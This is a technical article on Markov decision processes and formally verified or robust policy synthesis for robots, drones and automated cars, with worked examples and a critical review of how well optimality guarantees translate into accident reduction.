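# Optimal and verified decision policies in autonomous vehicles and robots

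## Markov decision processes and the case for optimal policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with partly random outcomes. Richard Bellman described the model in 1957. Engineers now use it to plan for robots, aircraft and automated cars, which must act even though a wheel may slip, a sensor may misread or a pedestrian may step off the kerb. Solving an MDP means computing a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in every state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a better expected result under the given model and objective.

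Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), who write software for solving MDPs, state in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* that in many applications in AI or autonomous systems "obtaining an optimal policy is safety-critical", and they give reducing the number of accidents as an example of the goal. If the goal is to minimise accidents, any policy short of the optimum leaves some avoidable accidents in place, and a faulty solver can produce such a policy without anyone noticing.

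The sentence appears in the version that the AAAI conference published on 11 April 2025, but not in the June 2024 preprint by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, whose introduction discusses only how far the solver can be trusted. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had written more cautiously in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that many safety-critical systems "could be modeled as MDPs", with the steering of an autonomous vehicle as the example. The 2025 sentence cites a 2018 study by Junges and colleagues of robot navigation among people, and *Motion Planning and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2010) by Lahijanian, Wasniewski and colleagues, which concerns a small indoor robot. Both works are about robots, not cars or aircraft, and whether the claim carries over to those vehicles depends a good deal on what "optimal"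 means in each case.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. If the robot tries to go east from a certain cell, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

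Most MDPs also have a reward r(s, a), a number that the decision-maker receives for taking action a in state s. A cost is a negative reward. The value function V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards. Over an endless run that total can be infinite, so planners usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. Discounting keeps the total finite, but it also makes later rewards count for less. This matters for safety because a crash further in the future then carries less weight in the planner's decision.

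The value function of an optimal policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state when the agent takes the best available action. Given the value function V, taking the maximising action in each state is an optimal policy. For finite MDPs with discounted rewards, some lookup table from states to actions does at least as well as any policy that depends on the whole history or chooses actions at random. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz gave a computer-checked proof of this.

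Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, and taking the result as the new guess. It repeats this until the values settle. They settle because averaging and maximising cannot increase the largest error in the guess, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it. The program can stop once every state's value has changed by less than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) in a round. The policy it then derives from V is ε-optimal, meaning its expected result is within ε of the best. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.0013.

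The same method can compute the highest probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard, known as a reachability probability. The goal has value 1, the hazard has value 0, and every other state takes the highest average next-state value among its actions, with no rewards or discount.

### A four-state example

Lahijanian and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP small enough to solve by hand. It has four states, q0 to q3. The only action in q0 leads to q1, which has three actions, a2, a3 and a4. The task is to reach q2 without passing through q3. This is written P max=? [¬R3 U R2], where R2 and R3 are the labels of q2 and q3, and the part in brackets means "not R3 until R2".

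Let x be the chance of success from q1, which is also the chance from q0, since q0 always leads to q1. Under a3 the robot is in q2 or q3 after one step, so x = 0.56. Under a2 it stays in q1 with probability 0.1 and can try again, so x = 0.5 + 0.1x, which gives x ≈ 0.556. Under a4 it never leaves q0 and q1, so x = 0.

| Action always taken in q1 | Where it leads | Chance of reaching q2 without q3 | Chance of entering q3 first |
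|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | q1 0.1, q2 0.5, q3 0.4 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| a3 | q2 0.56, q3 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| a4 | q0 0.8, q1 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy is a3, by a margin of 0.0044, or about four trips in a thousand. It still ends in q3 on 44 trips out of 100, so a policy can be the best available and still perform badly.

The loop through a4 shows why these calculations need care when there is no discount. Value iteration from a starting guess of 0 reaches 0.56 in two rounds and stays there. From a starting guess of 1 it stays at 1, because a4 leads back to states whose guess is also 1. Any number from 0.56 to 1 satisfies the equation, but only the smallest is the true probability, so Lahijanian and colleagues look for the smallest values that meet their constraints. Even with the correct values, a3 and a4 tie, because the average value after a4 is 0.8 · 0.56 + 0.2 · 0.56 = 0.56, the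 same as for a3. A program that breaks the tie in favour of a4 returns a policy that never reaches the goal.

### How a gap in optimality turns into crashes

Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1, nothing else is penalized, and there is no discounting. A policy's expected total penalty is then its crash probability, and the probability of staying safe is 1 minus that penalty. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives this construction for partially observable MDPs, in which the system cannot see its exact state; ordinary MDPs are a special case. After a crash, the model moves to a dead-end state so that the penalty applies only once.

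If the best policy crashes with probability p per trip, an ε-optimal policy therefore crashes with probability at most p + ε.

If the target is one crash in a million trips and the best policy just meets it, a guarantee with ε = 0.05 allows 50,001 crashes in a million trips. The actual policy may be far better, since ε is only an upper bound on the gap between it and the best policy, but the proof doesn't show that it is. For the guarantee to be useful here, ε would have to be around one in a million or smaller. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz ran their benchmarks with ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, which is sensible for the planning competition puzzles they were solving but would be a poor choice for a vehicle.

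Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that analysing safety-critical systems can take a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low, and that the available tools trade accuracy against computing time.

A bound of ε also doesn't convert directly to crashes when the objective includes anything besides crashes. If the cost of a policy is C times its crash probability plus its expected travel time, a policy within ε of the optimum can have a crash probability up to (ε + time saved)/C higher than the optimal policy's, where the time saved is the reduction in expected travel time. Part of the extra risk may therefore come from trading safety for a quicker trip. A value of ε can't be interpreted as a crash risk without the units of the objective.

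None of this requires the exact optimum. In the paper that contains the safety claim, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified an algorithm that computes approximate policies, with a proved bound on how far they fall short of the optimum. I think the defensible version of the claim is that safety requires this gap to be known and small relative to the accident rate.

### What discounting does to a distant crash

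With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a crash ten steps ahead counts for 60% of its full penalty, a crash 50 steps ahead for 8%, and a crash 100 steps ahead for 0.6%. A vehicle that chooses an action ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds.

Discounting can rank a more dangerous policy above a safer one. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. A policy that crashes on the first step in 1% of trips and is otherwise safe has a discounted cost of about 0.01, while a policy that always crashes at step 100 has a discounted cost of about 0.006. A solver that minimises discounted cost will therefore choose the second policy, which is optimal for that objective even though it always crashes.

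*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets a discounted safety value as the exact probability of staying safe on a trip that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. For γ = 0.95, such a trip lasts 20 steps on average, so the value is correct for a much shorter trip than the one the passenger is taking.

The obvious fix is to move γ closer to 1. For tasks that last at most H steps, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a sufficient condition: the discount distorts the probability of success by no more than ξ if γ is at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H). For a distortion of 0.01, γ = 0.9999 is enough for 100 steps and γ = 0.999999 is enough for 10,000. If every episode has the same length and gives a reward only at the end, the discount scales the value of every policy equally, so it doesn't change which policy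 is best. A larger γ can slow value iteration, because each round is only guaranteed to reduce the error to at most γ times its previous size. Cutting the error a thousandfold therefore takes up to 135 rounds at γ = 0.95 and up to about 69,000 at γ = 0.9999.

Discounting can still be defended when a planner recomputes its policy at every step, because the planner gives a crash more weight as it comes nearer and will often brake in time. This helps only while braking can still prevent the crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, usefully distinguish a discount used for convenience inside the solver from one that is part of the problem statement, and for trips with an end the problem itself should normally have no discount.

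Chakraborty and colleagues separate planning with discounted rewards from checking safety. They cite a proof that no discounted reward can express a safety objective exactly, though it can come arbitrarily close as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Their planner still uses its default discount of 0.95, but it only proposes actions. A separate program then computes the undiscounted probability that the finished controller stays safe, and rejects the controller if this probability is too low. In their worked example, a robot on a small grid must stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first candidate controller moves the robot right until it leaves the grid, and fails the check. The next stays safe with probability 0.729 and passes.

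### The policy that never moves

An undiscounted objective that counts only crashes can also produce an optimal policy that makes no progress. In the four-state example, if the only aim is to avoid q3, the best choice in q1 is always a4. The robot then moves back and forth between q0 and q1 forever, with a crash probability of 0. Similarly, a car can meet this objective by staying parked.

Among the driving agents compared in *DriveMind* (2025), those trained only with a penalty for collisions learned to drive at speeds near zero.

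So the objective has to reward progress, and it then trades collisions off against progress. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision, and the episode continues after a collision. An agent that hits one car and then reaches its goal gets 0.25, while one that stays put gets 0. If the road is clear, the optimal policy avoids the collision, since 1 is more than 0.25. But if the only way to the goal involves one collision, the optimal policy is to collide. These weights may be suitable for a simulator, where nobody gets hurt.

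Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial and error) for automated driving and could calculate total rewards under nine reward functions. Under seven of them, a trip that ends in a crash halfway receives a higher total reward than leaving the car parked.

They then asked how often a policy may crash before parking becomes the better choice. If a completed trip earns 1, parking earns 0 and a crash carries a penalty of C, driving is better as long as the crash probability is below 1/(1 + C). To put the break-even point at one crash in a million trips, the crash penalty must be about a million times the reward for a completed trip. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving beats parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as estimated for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. The human figures are rough,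 and one of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

A practical objection to heavy crash penalties is that a learning program crashes constantly at first, so it may learn not to drive at all and never improve. Knox and colleagues respond that the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right to me as far as it goes, because the problem is with the learning, not the objective. Another option is to cap the crash probability and optimise progress under the cap.

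### Where a guarantee can fail

A proof that a policy is optimal applies only to the model and objective given to the solver. Flaws in the model, the objective, the solver or the installed system can still cause an accident.

The transition probabilities in a model are usually estimates. If action a3 in the four-state example succeeds 55% of the time instead of 56%, a2 is the better choice, and the action proved optimal is the wrong one. An error of half a percentage point is enough to cause this. Lahijanian and colleagues also assume that the robot always knows which region it is in. They call this assumption restrictive but acceptable indoors, where radio tags can mark the regions. A missing event is worse than a wrong probability. If no state of the model contains a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, the solver computes a policy as though such pedestrians did not exist.

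An objective can fail because of its weights, its discount, or what it leaves out. Knox and colleagues mention passenger comfort, for example. If the reward counts only progress, it does not penalize hard braking or sharp acceleration.

Schäffeler's doctoral dissertation, *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2025), sorts the known faults in solvers into bugs in the code, algorithms that are unsound in theory, rounding errors, and mistakes in third-party libraries.

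The machine's sensors, brakes, deadlines and operators also matter. A planner that works out each action on the road may take too long or find no answer, so Chakraborty and colleagues prefer a controller that is complete and checked before it is deployed. A verified solver can also rely on unverified code. In the 2022 work of Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, an unverified program reads the problem from a file and passes it to the verified one.

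Testing, probabilistic model checking and machine-checked proof address different parts of this. Testing runs the program or the vehicle on chosen cases and shows how it behaves in them. It can expose faults anywhere, including in the sensors and brakes, but rare events require a very large number of tests. It takes about three million trips without a crash to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below one in a million trips. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of an event over all possible runs of a model. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, it can either verify that a requirement holds under every policy or find a policy that meets it. The answer is reliable only if the model is accurate and the checking software is correct. Machine-checked proof can show that the software is correct. In an interactive theorem prover such as Isabelle/HOL, a person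 writes a proof that a solver is correct, and a small trusted program checks every step down to the axioms. The resulting theorem holds for every input that meets its assumptions, which testing cannot establish. Those assumptions can be narrow. For example, the correctness guarantee for the 2022 solvers of Schäffeler and Abdulaziz applies when they calculate with exact fractions, but not to the faster version that uses ordinary floating-point numbers.

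## A mobile robot in a corridor maze

One of the two works that Schäffeler and Abdulaziz cite for their safety claim is a 2010 experiment in which Lahijanian and colleagues computed an optimal policy for a real robot, ran it and counted how often it succeeded. The robot was an iRobot Create, a wheeled platform about the size of a robot vacuum cleaner, with a laser range finder, a radio-tag reader and a small laptop on board. It drove through a maze of foam walls with nine corridors and five intersections. Lines of radio tags marked every boundary between a corridor and an intersection, so the software always had the robot's correct region.

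Four small programs steered the robot: FollowRoad, GoLeft, GoRight and GoStraight. Each took two laser readings at fixed angles, aimed at the midpoint between them, and slowed down when a wall came close. In a corridor the only choice was FollowRoad. At an intersection the policy had to choose a turn, and the turns were unreliable. If the laser readings for GoRight missed the opening on the right, the robot missed the turn.

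The MDP covers only this choice of controller. Lahijanian and colleagues made each state a pair, the robot's previous region and its current one. The current region alone would break the Markov property, because the angle at which the robot enters an intersection depends on the corridor it came from, and that angle affects the next turn. The two four-way and three three-way intersections have 17 openings in total, and the robot can cross each in two directions, which gives 34 states.

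To estimate the transition probabilities, they wrote a simulator with the robot's measured delays and sensor noise, and ran every available controller 500 times from every state. The 59 combinations of state and controller gave 29,500 simulated moves. They also measured four combinations, chosen at random, on the real robot and found no significant difference from the simulator.

### From a task to a policy

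Each region of the maze carried labels: Safe (S), Relatively safe (R), Unsafe, Medical supply (M) and Destination (D). One task was to reach the destination through Safe or Relatively safe regions only. In probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about chance and order in time, this becomes

P max=? [ (S ∨ R) U D ]

The sign ∨ means "or". The formula stands for the highest probability, over all policies, that the robot stays in regions labelled S or R until it reaches one labelled D. A stricter task allowed Relatively safe regions only where medical supplies were available, so its formula replaces R with (R ∧ M), where ∧ means "and".

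As before, states where the task is complete get the value 1, and states from which no policy can complete it get 0. Every other state q gets an unknown x(q), its best chance of success, and one inequality for each action a available there:

x(q) ≥ Σ P(q′ | q, a) · x(q′)

A linear programme, a standard method for optimising a sum under such inequalities, then finds the smallest values of x that satisfy all of them. These are the maximum probabilities, because each inequality requires a state's probability to be at least what one particular action achieves. The true maximum satisfies them all, and nothing lower does. In the four-state example, the inequalities for a2 and a3 reduce to x ≥ 0.556 and x ≥ 0.56, so the maximum probability is 0.56. The policy takes the action whose inequality holds with equality, which is a3 (ties such as the one with a4 need extra care).

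A formula of this kind has no discount or weights, so it avoids much of the trouble with rewards. A parked robot scores 0. But the formula treats entering an unsafe corridor and circling forever as equal failures. The best policy will therefore accept a large risk of entering an unsafe corridor for even a slightly higher chance of arriving, so it does not necessarily minimise accidents. The experiment did not measure accidents, because "unsafe" was only a label on the map. The corridors were all made of the same foam, and the four controllers handled obstacle avoidance.

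*Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2012) extended the method to tasks whose conditions include probabilities. One such task is to reach the destination only through regions from which the chance of entering a Relatively safe region next is below 0.5. The method can also minimise an expected cost, such as the effort of turning.

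For some of these nested tasks, the result is no longer optimal. Lahijanian and colleagues give a counterexample in which the robot must reach one destination while passing only through states from which it could reach another destination within two steps with probability at least 0.5. Two actions in the starting state meet that condition, but the algorithm keeps only one of them, and that one never leads to the required destination. The algorithm therefore returns a maximum probability of 0, when the true maximum is 0.5. Keeping every permissible policy would fix this, but the computation would grow exponentially. The algorithm does not approve bad policies, but it can miss good ones, so a result of 0 does not mean the task is impossible.

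### An optimal policy that usually fails

Lahijanian and colleagues computed the best policy for each task and simulated it 500 times. They also ran the two policies for the small maze 35 times each on the real robot. The 2012 tests in a larger maze, with 52 states, were run only in simulation.

| Task | Predicted maximum | 500 simulated runs | 35 real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze: Safe regions, or Relatively safe ones with medical supplies | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
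| Small maze: Safe or Relatively safe regions | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| Large maze: avoid Unsafe regions and those likely to lead to Relatively safe ones | 0.152 | 0.118 | – |
| Large maze: first destination, under further restrictions | 0.456 | 0.435 | – |
| Large maze: first destination, then a second | 0.259 | 0.244 | – |

The optimal policy for the strictest small-maze task fails 77% of the time. No other choice of turns does better in the model, so a better solver would not help.

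The turning controllers limit the robot's probability of success. In a video of the easier task, the robot passes through four intersections. If each turn worked 91% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed 69% of the time, which is close to the predicted 0.674. To complete the same route in 99.9% of runs, each turn would have to work about 99.97% of the time. The maximum probability of success rises as the low-level controllers become more reliable, as Lahijanian and colleagues noted in 2012, so this robot needed a better GoRight controller to fail less often.

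The experiment also can't show how much the optimisation improved the success rate, because Lahijanian and colleagues report runs of the optimal policies only, with no ordinary policy for comparison, such as always taking the shortest permitted route. If such a policy had reached a success rate of 0.65 on the easier task, the optimisation would have added about two successes in a hundred runs, but the gain would have been large if it had reached only 0.3.

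### How well 500 simulations fix a probability

Solving the larger maze took less than 0.06 seconds, but building its model by simulation took about eight hours. Estimating the probabilities therefore takes most of the time, and it also introduces most of the error.

If a turn succeeds in 56% of 500 simulated runs, the usual 95% margin of error is ±0.044. The two best actions in the four-state example differ by only 0.0044, a tenth of that margin. Reducing the margin to 0.0044 would take about 49,000 simulations of each action. With 500, the choice between two such actions is close to random, and the policy that the solver proves optimal may be optimal only for the estimated probabilities.

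A wrong choice between nearly equal actions does little harm. A more serious problem is that the solver picks the action with the highest estimate, and high estimates are more often too high than too low. Suppose two actions both succeed 56% of the time, and each success rate is estimated from 500 runs. The higher of the two estimates will average about 57.3%. With ten equal actions, the highest will average about 59.4%. The predicted success of an optimal policy therefore tends to be too high, and the error can grow with the number of choices along the way. Four of the five predictions in the table are above the simulated result, though gaps of this size have other possible explanations.

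Rare events are harder to estimate from simulation. If an action leads to a crash once in 1,000 tries, there is a 61% chance that 500 simulations contain no crash. If they contain none, a model built from raw counts sets the crash probability to 0, and the solver treats the action as perfectly safe. After 500 runs without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

The 500 simulated runs of the finished policies can test whether the Markov assumption holds. They can't show whether the simulator differs from the robot, because the same simulator supplied the transition probabilities. Lahijanian and colleagues attribute the small gaps between prediction and simulation to remaining non-Markovian behaviour. That is plausible, but sampling error could also explain them. Even if the prediction were exact, a gap as large as the largest relative one, 0.152 against 0.118, would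 arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and there were five comparisons in which it could occur.

The real runs test the simulator, but 35 runs is a small sample. The rates 0.229 and 0.629 correspond to 8 and 22 successes, with 95% confidence intervals of 10% to 40% and 45% to 79%, so the close agreement between 0.227 and 0.229 is partly luck.

A test at the 5% level that finds no difference doesn't make it 95% certain that there is none, so Lahijanian and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that experiment and simulation match "with a minimum certainty of 0.95". With 35 runs, the test would often miss a difference of ten percentage points. The runs do rule out large errors, such as a policy whose true success rate is 60% on the harder task or 20% on the easier one. Estimating a rate near 0.227 to within ±0.02 would take about 1,700 runs.

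This evidence is good enough for a robot among foam walls, and few robotics experiments of the time would have done better. A claim about accidents would need much stronger evidence.

### Planning against the worst case in a range

One way to model uncertain transition probabilities is to use an interval MDP, which gives a range for each probability instead of a single number. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Radboud University, gives the example of a commuter who knows only that the bus is cancelled with probability between 0.20 and 0.65 and that a bicycle trip is delayed with probability between 0.08 and 0.12. The model allows any set of probabilities that stays within the ranges and adds up to 1.

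A robust policy is one with the best guaranteed result: for each policy, take the least favourable probabilities in the ranges, and then choose the policy that does best under them. Robust value iteration computes it with one change to the ordinary update. For each action it first finds the worst permitted probabilities, and only then compares the actions:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over permitted P of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

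Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, with the values and ranges below.

| Outcome | Value | Estimated probability | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.65 |
| Corridor, from which half the runs succeed | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.25 | 0.20 |
| Hazard | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.15 |

The worst-case calculation first gives every outcome the lowest probability in its range. These probabilities sum to 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 goes to the outcomes in order of value, lowest first. The hazard gets 0.10, which brings it to its upper bound, and the corridor gets the other 0.05. The action's value is then 0.65 + 0.5 · 0.20 = 0.75, compared with 0.80 with the estimated probabilities.

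Now suppose a second action reaches the goal with an estimated probability of 0.78 and otherwise ends in the hazard, and that many more tests have narrowed its range to 0.77–0.79. Ordinary value iteration picks the first action because its estimate is higher (0.80 against 0.78), while robust value iteration picks the second because its worst case is better (0.77 against 0.75). Robust value iteration repeats this step for every state until the values converge. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the real chance of success is at least the computed value.

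The method is pessimistic because it assumes that every action in every state can have its own worst case, independently of the others. Badings notes that this is often unrealistic for a drone, because the same wind blows in neighbouring places. A model that tracks these dependencies gives less pessimistic results but is much harder to solve.

### From samples to ranges

The simplest source for the ranges is Hoeffding's inequality. After N samples, the true probability lies within √(ln(2/β) / 2N) of the observed frequency, except with probability at most β. For N = 500 and β = 0.05, this is ±0.061. This range is wider than the usual margin of ±0.044 because it holds exactly for every N and every true probability.

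A policy depends on many ranges, and all of them must hold at once. If each of the 59 combinations in the small maze had three possible outcomes, there would be 177 ranges. For 95% confidence that they all hold, each would have to be about ±0.094.

Badings derives another kind of range, which is much tighter for probabilities near 0 or 1 and slightly wider near the middle. This suits safety problems, where the outcomes that matter most are rare. If an outcome never occurred in 3,200 samples and β = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality allows its true probability to be as high as 2.9%, while Badings' formula allows at most 0.42%. Badings mentions that an older statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, would be tighter still.

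In the main test, a simulated drone must reach a target zone within 64 time steps without hitting any obstacles, in turbulence from a standard model of wind gusts. The drone's state is its position and velocity in three dimensions. Badings divides this space into 25,515 regions, which become the states of an interval MDP. Each action steers towards a chosen point, and the wind then pushes the drone off it. The spread around the point is the same wherever the drone started, so the same wind samples can be used for every region where the action is available. A few thousand samples are therefore enough for a model with millions of transitions.

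The policy had to succeed with a probability of at least 0.75. The program started with 25 wind samples and doubled the number until it could guarantee that probability, at 3,200 samples. Badings simulated the policy from each sample size 10,000 times, and the share of successful flights was always above the guaranteed value.

For comparison, Badings also built an ordinary MDP from the raw frequencies. The resulting policy was provably optimal for that MDP, but its predicted success rate was much higher than the drone achieved in simulation. Badings explains that the errors in single transitions are small but add up over millions of them. The preference for overestimated actions described above also raises the predicted rate.

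Badings' theorem gives no guarantee for the drone result, because it sums β over every pair of an action and a region, and with β = 0.01 and 25,515 regions the sum is far above 1. The evidence for this drone is therefore the 10,000 simulations. A much smaller β would fix this, and the ranges widen only slowly as β shrinks. At β = 10⁻¹², the upper bound on the probability of an outcome never seen in 3,200 samples would be about 1.1% instead of 0.42%. Reaching 0.75 might then take more samples.

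More samples don't help if the model itself is wrong. In another experiment, Badings plans for a drone that moves along a line and whose mass is somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25, with a nominal value of 1. The drone has to reach a given position within 12 steps without going too fast. A policy computed only for the nominal mass violates its guarantee from some starting points, and in simulated flights with a mass of 0.75 the drone leaves the safe zone. A policy computed for the whole range keeps its guarantee for every mass in that range and for some outside it.

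This protection limits the size of the problems that can be solved. Badings could handle six state variables when the wind was the only uncertainty, but no more than three when the parameters were also uncertain. Both methods also assume that the software always has the exact state. The sampled ranges are valid only if the wind in operation follows the same distribution as the wind in the samples, so a drone whose samples came from spring breezes has no guarantee in a winter storm.

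### Choosing the cheapest of many safe policies

Most vehicles, unlike the drone, have nonlinear equations of motion. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, build interval MDPs for nonlinear systems. They assume that the noise distribution is known, so they compute the ranges from the grid rather than from samples. Each grid cell contains many exact positions, and the chance of moving to a given neighbouring cell differs between them. The range runs from the lowest to the highest chance over the whole cell.

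Riccardi and colleagues then deliberately give up some of the guaranteed probability of success. In earlier methods, each action in the interval MDP stood for one precise control input, such as a steering angle, so the finished policy left no choice of input. In theirs, each action stands for a small set of inputs, and the guarantee holds for all of them. While the vehicle drives, a second program picks the permitted input that minimizes a chosen quantity, such as fuel use. If that program finds no solution in time, the vehicle can use any input from the set. A larger set allows greater reductions in that quantity but widens the probability ranges, which lowers the guaranteed probability of success.

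In Riccardi and colleagues' best case, a simulated car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. The average cost fell by 52.8%, while the guaranteed probability of success fell from 0.991 to 0.987. For a simple model of a steered car, the cost fell by 2.3% and the guarantee fell from 0.997 to 0.992. When they made the sets slightly larger for the steered car, the guarantee dropped to 0.121 and the cost rose.

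They describe the losses as small, which is true relative to the success rate, but the increase in failures is proportionally much larger. For the climbing car, the permitted number of failures in 1,000 runs rises from 9 to 13. For the steered car it rises from 3 to 8, in return for a saving of 2.3%. That could be a good trade for a warehouse robot but a very bad one for a car with passengers, and whoever sets the required probability has to decide.

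These figures are guaranteed minimums, so the real success rates may be higher. The 100 simulations that Riccardi and colleagues ran for each setting are enough to compare costs, but too few to distinguish 9 failures in 1,000 from 13. On a laptop, the method is also too slow for a vehicle in traffic, taking about seven seconds to choose each input for the climbing car and four to five seconds for the steered one.

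## A robot sharing a sidewalk with a pedestrian

The corridor robot was alone in its maze. The other study that Schäffeler and Abdulaziz cite for their safety claim, *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018), models a robot that shares a grid with a person whose movements it can't control. Both exist only in software. The robot has to reach the other side without occupying the same cell as the person. On its turn it moves one cell forward or turns 90 degrees on the spot, and then the person takes a step. The model doesn't penalize the robot for passing in the next cell, no matter how close that would be on a real sidewalk.

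### Predicting the person's next step

The modelled person's tasks are to follow the path, avoid obstacles and collect litter. Waypoints mark the path on the grid, and every waypoint, obstacle and piece of litter disappears once the person reaches it. The person faces one of eight directions and can step straight ahead, or turn 45 degrees left or right and step that way.

To predict the step, the model finds the nearest waypoint, obstacle and piece of litter, and measures the distance and angle to each. For each task, a table turns the distance and angle into three scores, one per movement. The model then multiplies each task's scores by a weight and adds them up.

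The scores and weights come from Rothkopf and Ballard's (2013) method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that infers the rewards that best explain observed walks. The data came from experiments in which people walked through a virtual environment.

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016), an earlier account of the work, gives an example in which an obstacle is two cells ahead of the person and one cell to the right.

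| Task | Weight | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the obstacle | 0.414 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| Collect the litter | 0.215 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Follow the path | 0.369 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Weighted sum q | | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

A softmax function turns these sums into probabilities:

P(m) = e^(q(m)/τ) / Σ e^(q(m′)/τ)

Here m is one of the three movements, the sum runs over all three, and the temperature τ sets how much the person's choice of movement varies. At τ = 0.075, the person goes straight with probability 83%, left with 16% and right with 0.7%. At τ = 0.5, the same scores give 44%, 35% and 21%. When τ is near zero, the person almost always makes the highest-scoring movement, and when τ is very high, the three movements are almost equally likely.

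### When the data don't settle the step

In the example, a second obstacle on the person's left is exactly as far away as the one on the right. If the person is attending to the left one, the weighted sums become 0.53, 0.94 and 0.43, and at τ = 0.075 the chance of a left turn falls from 16% to 0.5%. The scores don't indicate which obstacle a person would attend to. Junges and colleagues point out that such ties almost never occur on a real street but are common on a grid. Missing data can leave the same kind of gap if no volunteer was ever in a comparable situation, but the experiments covered only ties.

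Junges and colleagues keep both sets of probabilities in the model, and the choice between them is outside the robot's control. Averaging the two cases would put the chance of a left turn at 8%, but nothing in the data supports that figure, and the solver would use it as if it were known to be correct.

This makes the problem a stochastic game, an MDP with two players. One player chooses the robot's moves, and the other settles each open question about the person. If V(s) is the probability that the robot crosses safely from state s, then

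- on the robot's turn, V(s) = max over the robot's moves of V(s′)
- on the person's turn, V(s) = min over the open choices k of Σ Pₖ(m) · V(s′ₘ)

where Pₖ holds the movement probabilities under choice k and s′ₘ is the state after movement m. The minimum plays the same part as the worst case in an interval MDP, except that the solver picks from a short list of distributions instead of a range.

Suppose the robot considers stopping in the cell the person would enter by turning left. The chance of a crash on the next step is 16% if the person attends to the right-hand obstacle and 0.5% if they attend to the other one, so the solver uses 16%. For the cell straight ahead, the chances are 83% and 99% respectively, so the solver uses 99%. Because the worst case depends on where the robot is, no fixed tie-breaking rule produces it everywhere. The resulting guarantee holds however ties are broken,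 even if they go against the robot at every step.

Junges and colleagues modeled the pedestrian in two ways. In one, the pedestrian ignores the robot, so the robot can't rely on the pedestrian to step aside. In the other, the pedestrian treats the robot as another stationary obstacle. The researchers had no suitable data on how people avoid a moving robot.

### Ten steps or thirty

To study the trade-off between speed and safety, Junges and colleagues returned to an ordinary MDP. They removed the ties by assuming that the person attends to the obstacle closest to straight ahead, or to the left one in a tie. On an 8×8 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints, they asked how likely the robot was to get across without a crash within 10 steps and within 30.

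| Policy | Across safely within 10 steps | Across safely within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 92% | 93% |
| Patient | 90% | 99% |

The hurried policy is best for the 10-step goal. The patient policy safely completes two fewer crossings in a hundred by step 10, but six more by step 30. The robot does not cross safely by step 30 in 7% of cases under the hurried policy and 1% under the patient one. These figures include late arrivals as well as crashes, so they are upper limits on the chance of a crash on the way.

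These policies lie on a Pareto curve, the set of results in which neither probability can rise without the other falling. A robot that chose between the two by flipping a coin before each trip would get 91% within 10 steps and 96% within 30, and the curve between them is at least as good as any such mixture. Every point on the curve is optimal for some way of combining the two goals. If the 10-step probability has weight w and the 30-step probability 1 − w, the hurried policy beats the patient one only when 0.02w > 0.06(1 − w), that is, when w > 0.75. The operator could also set a floor, say 95% within 30 steps, and take the fastest policy that meets it. A person has to choose the weight or floor, and until then "the optimal policy" is undefined. On a sidewalk, there seems to be little reason to choose the hurried policy.

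Both rows also depend on the tie-breaking rule. The worst-case probabilities in the full game are no higher than these.

### Three billion states

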